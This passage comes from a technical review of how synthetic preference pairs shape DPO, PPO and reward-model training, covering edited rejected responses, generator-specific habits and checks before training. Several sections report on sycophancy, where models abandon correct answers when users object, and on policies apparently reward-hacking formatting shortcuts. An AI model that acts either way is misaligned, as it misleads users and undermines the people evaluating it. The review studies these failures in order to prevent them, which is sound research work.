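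Wang and colleagues also used one dataset, which mixed revised pairs with five other kinds of pair, to train Yi-6B-Chat with DPO and with PPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.8% to 19.0% with DPO and 14.1% with PPO, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 4.1% to 5.5% with DPO and 4.9% with PPO. PPO scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, 6.7 to 6.6. Revised pairs were only about a sixth of the mixture, so these results don't show which optimizer makes better use of them. The larger gains under DPO may have occurred because the 34-billion-parameter model wrote most of the text, and only DPO trains the policy directly on stored responses.

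### Spoiling good answers

Making an answer worse is usually easier than making it better, and the builder can be fairly sure which response should be preferred. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train MediPhi, a small medical model, in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*. They took 130,000 high-quality examples of clinical tasks and had GPT-4o write a slightly wrong version of each output. They fine-tuned the model on a larger set of correct outputs, then ran DPO with the wrong versions as rejected responses.

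MediPhi's average over 12 clinical datasets rose only slightly, from 43.0 to 43.4. When Corbeil and colleagues applied the same two stages to the general model that MediPhi came from, fine-tuning raised the average from 36.5 to 42.2 and DPO didn't change it. This is roughly what we would expect from the toy example. Fine-tuning had already made outputs like the chosen ones probable, and DPO then made errors less probable that GPT-4o had invented and MediPhi may rarely have made. The paper didn't compare these pairs with the model's own mistakes, so we can't tell whether better-chosen errors would have helped more.

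A cheaper method is to use any wrong answer. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained small models on questions from a medical licensing exam. The correct option was the chosen response, and one of the three incorrect options, picked at random, was the rejected one. The figures are the share of 500 test questions counted as correct:

| Model | Before training | Supervised | DPO |
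|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO did worse than supervised training for the two initially stronger models and better for the weakest one. The stronger models' DPO loss fell almost to zero after about 400 updates. Tanna and Jindal conclude that random wrong answers are too easy to reject for a model that already does well in the subject, and that almost-right answers would have been more informative.

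That is plausible, but they didn't try near misses, and the wrong options in a licensing exam are hardly arbitrary, since examiners write them to tempt students. The DPO figures also come from single runs. The scoring is inconsistent too. The paper defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference exactly, yet it reports an average word overlap far below the share of exact matches, which is impossible because every exact match has complete overlap. The exact-match figures probably count answers that only contain the right words, so they may favor longer answers.

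Another test by Jin and colleagues suggests that synthetic rejected responses are a problem partly because a machine wrote them. In their book-review task, replacing these responses with other users' real reviews raised DPO's word-overlap score from 0.332 to 0.360. People had now written both sides of each pair, so DPO could no longer learn from differences between human and machine text. DPO improved on all three of their measures, but the result doesn't generalize, since some other methods of choosing pairs scored higher with machine-written rejected responses.

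### Flaws that leave no trace of editing

Asking a model for a bad answer tends to produce obviously bad text. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by changing the question instead of asking for a worse answer. A language model answers the original question, and that answer is the chosen response. The model then writes a related but different question and answers it as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original question.

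For the student with the late assignment, the altered question might be how to ask for an extension before the deadline. A good answer to that question would be fluent, polite and complete, but wrong for someone whose deadline has passed. A model can identify this flaw only by comparing the answer with the original question.

Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 such pairs to train a judge, starting from Llama 3 70B Instruct. For each pair, the judge wrote up to 15 explanations, each ending in a verdict. They fine-tuned the judge on one explanation per pair that reached the intended verdict, then repeated the process with the improved judge. They dropped pairs for which no explanation reached the intended verdict, which removed some bad labels but also some of the hardest cases.

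The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round of training and 88.3% after five. It reached 87.0% after four rounds of the same training on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. In a separate single-round comparison, using altered questions gave 83.8%, while directly asking for bad answers gave 80.7%. Both methods used the same prompts, so the difference is reasonably good evidence that how a builder introduces a flaw matters.

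The rest of the improvement is harder to interpret. Most of it came from two of RewardBench's four categories, safety and difficult chat questions. The score on the difficult chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but many of them use the same trick of pairing a question with an answer to a slightly different one, so the training pairs resembled the test. The judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench conversations, and it rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2's validation pairs.

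These results concern a judge that writes explanations, not a reward model that gives a numerical score or a policy trained with DPO. A reward model should also benefit, since it too would have to read the question. The pairs look less promising for DPO, because the policy would seldom answer the wrong question so completely, and training it not to would probably change little. A developer using DPO could instead use the trained judge to label the policy's own samples.

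### Using edits in both directions

An edit that damages a response can make the feature it removes look more important than it is. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rubrics on Trial* when building rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring responses to a particular question. They wanted to know whether each proposed criterion was necessary.

In one of their examples, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two steps. A response that meets the criterion factors 21 and 27 and then establishes that 29 is prime. An editor told to break the criterion removes both steps and leaves only the final choice. A judge prefers the original, which makes the criterion look necessary. But a response written from scratch could be just as good with only one step, noting that 29 is the only option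 not divisible by 3.

Yang and colleagues test each new criterion with two pairs. For the revised-worse pair, a model writes a response that satisfies the criterion, and an editor changes the response as little as possible so that it violates the criterion. For the revised-better pair, a model writes the best response it can without satisfying the criterion, and an editor changes the response to comply. A separate model checks that both versions still meet the other criteria. They add the criterion to the rubric only if the version that satisfies it wins both comparisons.

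On nine sets of response pairs, rubrics built with only the worsening edits picked the better response 76.1% of the time, compared with 77.3% for only the improving edits and 79.2% for both. Rubrics written in a single pass, without any edit-based tests, reached 71.1%. The difference between the two directions is small, but combining them helped on eight of the nine sets.

This experiment used the pairs to choose criteria, not to train a reward model or policy, so it doesn't show whether improving or worsening responses makes better training data. It does show a flaw that would also affect reward models. If every rejected response is a good one with something missing, the reward model may learn to value whatever the editor removed, including steps that a good answer doesn't need. Adding strong answers that take a different approach would counteract this.

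A reward model's mistakes can also guide the choice of flaws. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) looked for good responses that their reward model scored too low and bad ones that it scored too high. To find good responses with low scores, they had a model trained on the preferred responses write a new response token by token, picking from its likeliest options the one that most reduced the reward. To find bad responses with high scores, they had a model trained on reversed labels pick the likely option that most increased the reward. These responses serve the same purpose as targeted flaws, because each isolates something that the reward model gets wrong, though they are newly written rather than edited.

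They generated such responses for only 5% of the training pairs, kept those that reversed the reward model's ranking, and retrained it on the enlarged dataset. The new reward model was generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled words, though slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but each test set had 512 pairs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

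Pathmanathan and Huang then used the retrained reward model for best-of-16 sampling, for PPO, and for labelling pairs of SFT samples for DPO. In all three cases, the responses were at least slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model. The DPO policy trained only on its starting model's own responses, labelled by a reward model that had been trained on the artificial failures. A builder can likewise train a reward model on deliberately flawed text to improve the labels, without having DPO lower the probability of responses that the policy would never write.

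## Unwanted traits carried by the models that wrote the pairs

A builder who makes a pair by editing a response controls how the two sides differ. Pairing responses from two different models doesn't give the builder this control. If one generator (a model that writes responses for the data) supplies every chosen response and another supplies every rejected one, any trait that distinguishes the two generators' responses predicts the label.

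Curci and colleagues calculate how accurately a single feature predicts the label as one half plus half the difference between the rates at which the two generators produce that feature. When bulleted lists appeared in 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, the accuracy was 75%. In 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has a list, so a guess based on lists is right. In another 38%, both responses have a list or neither does, so the guess is a coin flip and is right half the time.

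Overall rates can hide a stronger signal within subsets of the prompts. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are coding. The chosen generator uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the rejected generator does the reverse. Both use headings in 55% of answers overall, so headings don't appear to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Within each subject, however, the presence or absence of headings identifies the chosen response 85% of the time, and the policy can condition on the subject because the prompt is part of its input.

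Several weak habits together can also predict the label better than any one of them. If ten unrelated features each appear in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, any single feature predicts which response in a pair was chosen with 60% accuracy. Picking the response with more of the ten features raises the accuracy to about 81%.

### What single pairs of generators did to training

To test the effect, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference data, whose original responses came from many models and whose labels came from a judge. They generated new responses with five pairs of models, always choosing the larger model's response. OLMo2-1B-SFT, which gained 4.8 points from the original data, changed by between −0.9 and +0.7 points with the single pairs, for a mean of −0.1. Other models showed the same pattern:

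| Trained model | Many generators, with a judge | One pair of generators (mean of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +3.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

*Average change over seven benchmarks, in points.*

Length alone does not seem to explain the poor results. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% for chosen responses in the original data. But OLMo 2 7B's response was longer than OLMo 2 1B's in only 48% of pairs, and those two models did no better.

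Formatting distinguished the generators even without length as a clue. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 features of answers to grade-school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. They tested it on two pairs of generators, including an OLMo 2 pair whose answers barely differed in length. The classifier scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% of the time for the other.

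During DPO, the policy's implicit reward also ranked single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. The evidence is suggestive, but a judge's labels are noisier than those from a fixed rule, and noisy labels are harder to fit whether or not the policy has found a shortcut. The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, which would have tested this directly.

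Instead, they added more generators, sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always choosing the response from the higher tier. This closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the judged data for three of the four models, and none of it for Mistral. The fix could only be partial, because recognising all nine models would still be enough to predict every label. But responses from the middle tier appeared as both chosen and rejected, so a single habit was less useful for predicting the label. The nine models' responses also differed in quality from the original pairs, which may account for some of the gain.

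### Why another group found the opposite

Geng and colleagues found that data from one pair of small Qwen models worked as well as the data from many models for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Their choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement, because Tülu 3 averages 66.1 with either dataset when AlpacaEval 2, the only open-ended chat test among the 11 benchmarks, is excluded.

Length may explain part of it. In their best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), so the model could not lower the DPO loss just by writing longer responses. But the OLMo 2 pairs failed, which shows that removing this shortcut isn't enough.

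The size of the trained models is unlikely to be the reason. Geng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest drop in the other study was also in a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen1.5 7B Chat. It lost 3.0 points with responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B but gained 1.1 with the original data.

Tuning is a more likely reason for the disagreement. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often badly damaged models trained on single pairs, and they had to search much lower rates to compare the datasets fairly. Geng and colleagues never went above 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their main runs, and they also searched over dataset sizes and random seeds. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved. A builder who wants to use a single pair should at least compare it with a mixed pool on the model they plan to train.

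### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

A model can score well on average and still have a harmful habit, because most benchmarks don't test for one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues tested the open model Olmo 3 7B for sycophantic agreement. After the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?", and the test records whether the model switches to a wrong answer. Averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections, the model switched 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after later reinforcement learning.

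Most of the rise came from the half of the data in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 38%, compared with 21% for the half in which GPT-4.1 picked winners from a pool of models.

The pairs themselves don't appear to favor sycophancy. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none with a sycophantic reply. A language model judge found that about 6% of chosen responses agreed with an opinion of the user's, as did about 6% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so if anything, the labels discouraged agreement with falsehoods.

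What predicted the outcome was how the generators behaved elsewhere. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on responses from different pairs of generators, and compared each trained model's sycophancy with

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

where *s*_c and *s*_r are the chosen and rejected generators' own rates on the same test. This follows the density-ratio formula, in which DPO learns the log of how much more often the chosen side does something. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation (R² = 0.76). Some of the individual results are more awkward:

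| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Their rates | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |

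The OLMo 2 rows are good evidence for the theory because the smaller model is more sycophantic there, and the trained model's sycophancy follows the chosen model's sycophancy rather than its size. The last two rows are evidence against the theory, because choosing Qwen3 14B's responses doubled the SFT model's rate of sycophancy even though Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B.

The strong correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gives in to an objection and so produces extreme log-ratios. Without the six pairs that include it, R² falls to about 0.2. A large log-ratio is therefore a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee safety. Trait differences were also an unreliable guide in Geng and colleagues' safety results. Llama 3.2 3B resists attempts to trick it into unsafe answers better than Llama 3.2 1B does, but choosing its responses over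 the 1B model's still lowered Tülu's resistance score from 90.1 to 82.0.

Reversing the labels cut sycophancy to 0.6%, but it is impractical because it also trained the model to prefer a far weaker generator's text. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the model began to write long answers that the test cut off.

The measured rise also depends on the kind of objection. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the rate after DPO was almost the same, at 96.7%. But DPO made the model give in to vaguer objections, which it had mostly resisted before.

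### Other losses and attempts to filter the data

Using a different direct loss did not help. On the same data, KTO gave a rate of 34%, APO-zero 32%, and SimPO and ORPO, two losses without a reference model, 39% and 44%. The runs labelled IPO and APO-down reached 42% and 44%, but many of their replies contained no usable answer. The paper also cites a different method with the same initials for IPO, so those results are weak evidence about the squared loss. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone gave 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Much of the effect therefore comes from the contrast with the model that wrote the rejected responses.

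Next, Blank and colleagues looked for the pairs responsible for the sycophancy. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the sycophancy test, then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the direction most similar to that change. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier work. Another method picked the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage yielding to pressure, but these pairs raised the rate by less than 3 points more than random pairs did.

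They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the data. The effect of sample size supports this conclusion, as random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 pairs from the Qwen3 half gave rates of 14%, 27% and 31%. A thinly spread signal also means that a filter which leaves 200,000 pairs may leave more than enough to produce the full effect, even if it removes some of the worst pairs.

Changing the models that wrote the responses worked better. The released Tülu 3 8B model was trained on judged pairs from a large pool of models, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

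### Whether a reward model avoids the problem

A reward model is trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so it can learn a generator's habits for the same reason. Evidence from video suggests that this can go unnoticed. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one popular test of video reward models, one could predict 74.1% of the human preferences knowing only which two generators made the videos. That test ranked nine reward models in the same order as a test of whether they scored a larger generator's video above a smaller one's.

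One generator may really be better, so a reward model could score highly on such pairs either by judging quality or by recognising the source, and the score alone doesn't show which. When Li and colleagues shuffled segments of a video without changing the frames, people always preferred the original, but the best reward model did so only 60.8% of the time. They then trained a reward model on 160,000 pairs, most of which differed in only one property. On a separate benchmark, it scored 3.8 points higher than a model trained from the same base on a larger human-labelled dataset.

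For text, the best evidence is about models agreeing with users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when annotators favour replies that endorse a user's mistaken belief. Suppose the reward model scores every such reply 0.2 points above every correction. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by e², or about 7.4. An SFT model that endorses it 30% of the time would end up endorsing it 76% of the time, while one that starts at 1% would reach only 7%.

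Training can make a model agree with users more often even when agreeing replies score lower on average than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. The absurd replies pull the average score for agreement slightly below that for correction, so a policy held very close to the SFT model would agree less. With beta at 0.1, however, the tactful replies' high scores outweigh the absurd replies' low ones, and the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 52.

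To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a user's doubt or mistaken guess. Three public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The agreeing replies came from a different system prompt, so they may also have been more confident or encouraging, and some of the bias could be towards that style. A public PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point, but it was not trained for this experiment.

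This mechanism needs labels that favour agreement, which the Olmo 3 pairs don't have. Blank and colleagues tried only direct losses and supervised training, so it is unknown whether a reward model fitted to those pairs would reward giving in to an objection. PPO can't reinforce what the policy never writes, but this usual protection would be weak here because the SFT model already gives in 12% of the time.

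The reward-model route offers a better chance of repair. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of agreeing replies can stop sycophancy from rising while changing the ideal policy as little as possible. In the example with a constant gap, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained with PPO may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

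### Checks before training

Whichever optimizer is used, a builder can first count how often each generator appears among the preferred and rejected responses, and measure how well the two generators' names alone predict the label. The builder can then train a classifier on length and formatting alone, test it on prompts it wasn't trained on, and score it separately for each subject. There is no accepted safe threshold, but a score near 100% means that a model can fit the labels without learning anything about quality. The most direct remedy is to mix generators so that each one writes the preferred response in some pairs and the rejected response in others.

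Reading the pairs would not have revealed the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data, so the builder should also run the generators through the behavioural tests that the finished model must pass, including tests for sycophancy and unsafe answers. If several models wrote the responses, the builder can average their failure rates separately for the chosen and rejected sides, weighting each model by how many responses it contributed. If the chosen side does much worse than the rejected side on a test, the generators on the chosen side need replacing, regardless of their average benchmark score.

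With DPO, the remaining check needs to be a large pilot run. Olmo 3's sycophancy rate had risen by only 2 points at 10,000 pairs, which a builder could easily dismiss, but it had more than doubled at 50,000. The pilot should use the learning rate planned for the full run and test behaviours that the pairs don't mention.

With PPO, the builder can test the fitted reward model before using it to train the policy. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes superficial features of responses while keeping their meaning, and tracks how far the reward margin moves and whether the preference flips. It does this during training and gives less weight to pairs that are sensitive to these changes. A builder can run the same test once on a finished reward model.

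For sycophancy, the test should include conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer, with some replies that maintain the answer and others that abandon it. The replies should come from the policy where possible, and the two groups should match in length and tone. Because PPO trains the policy toward high-scoring replies, the builder should compare the highest scores in each group as well as the average scores.
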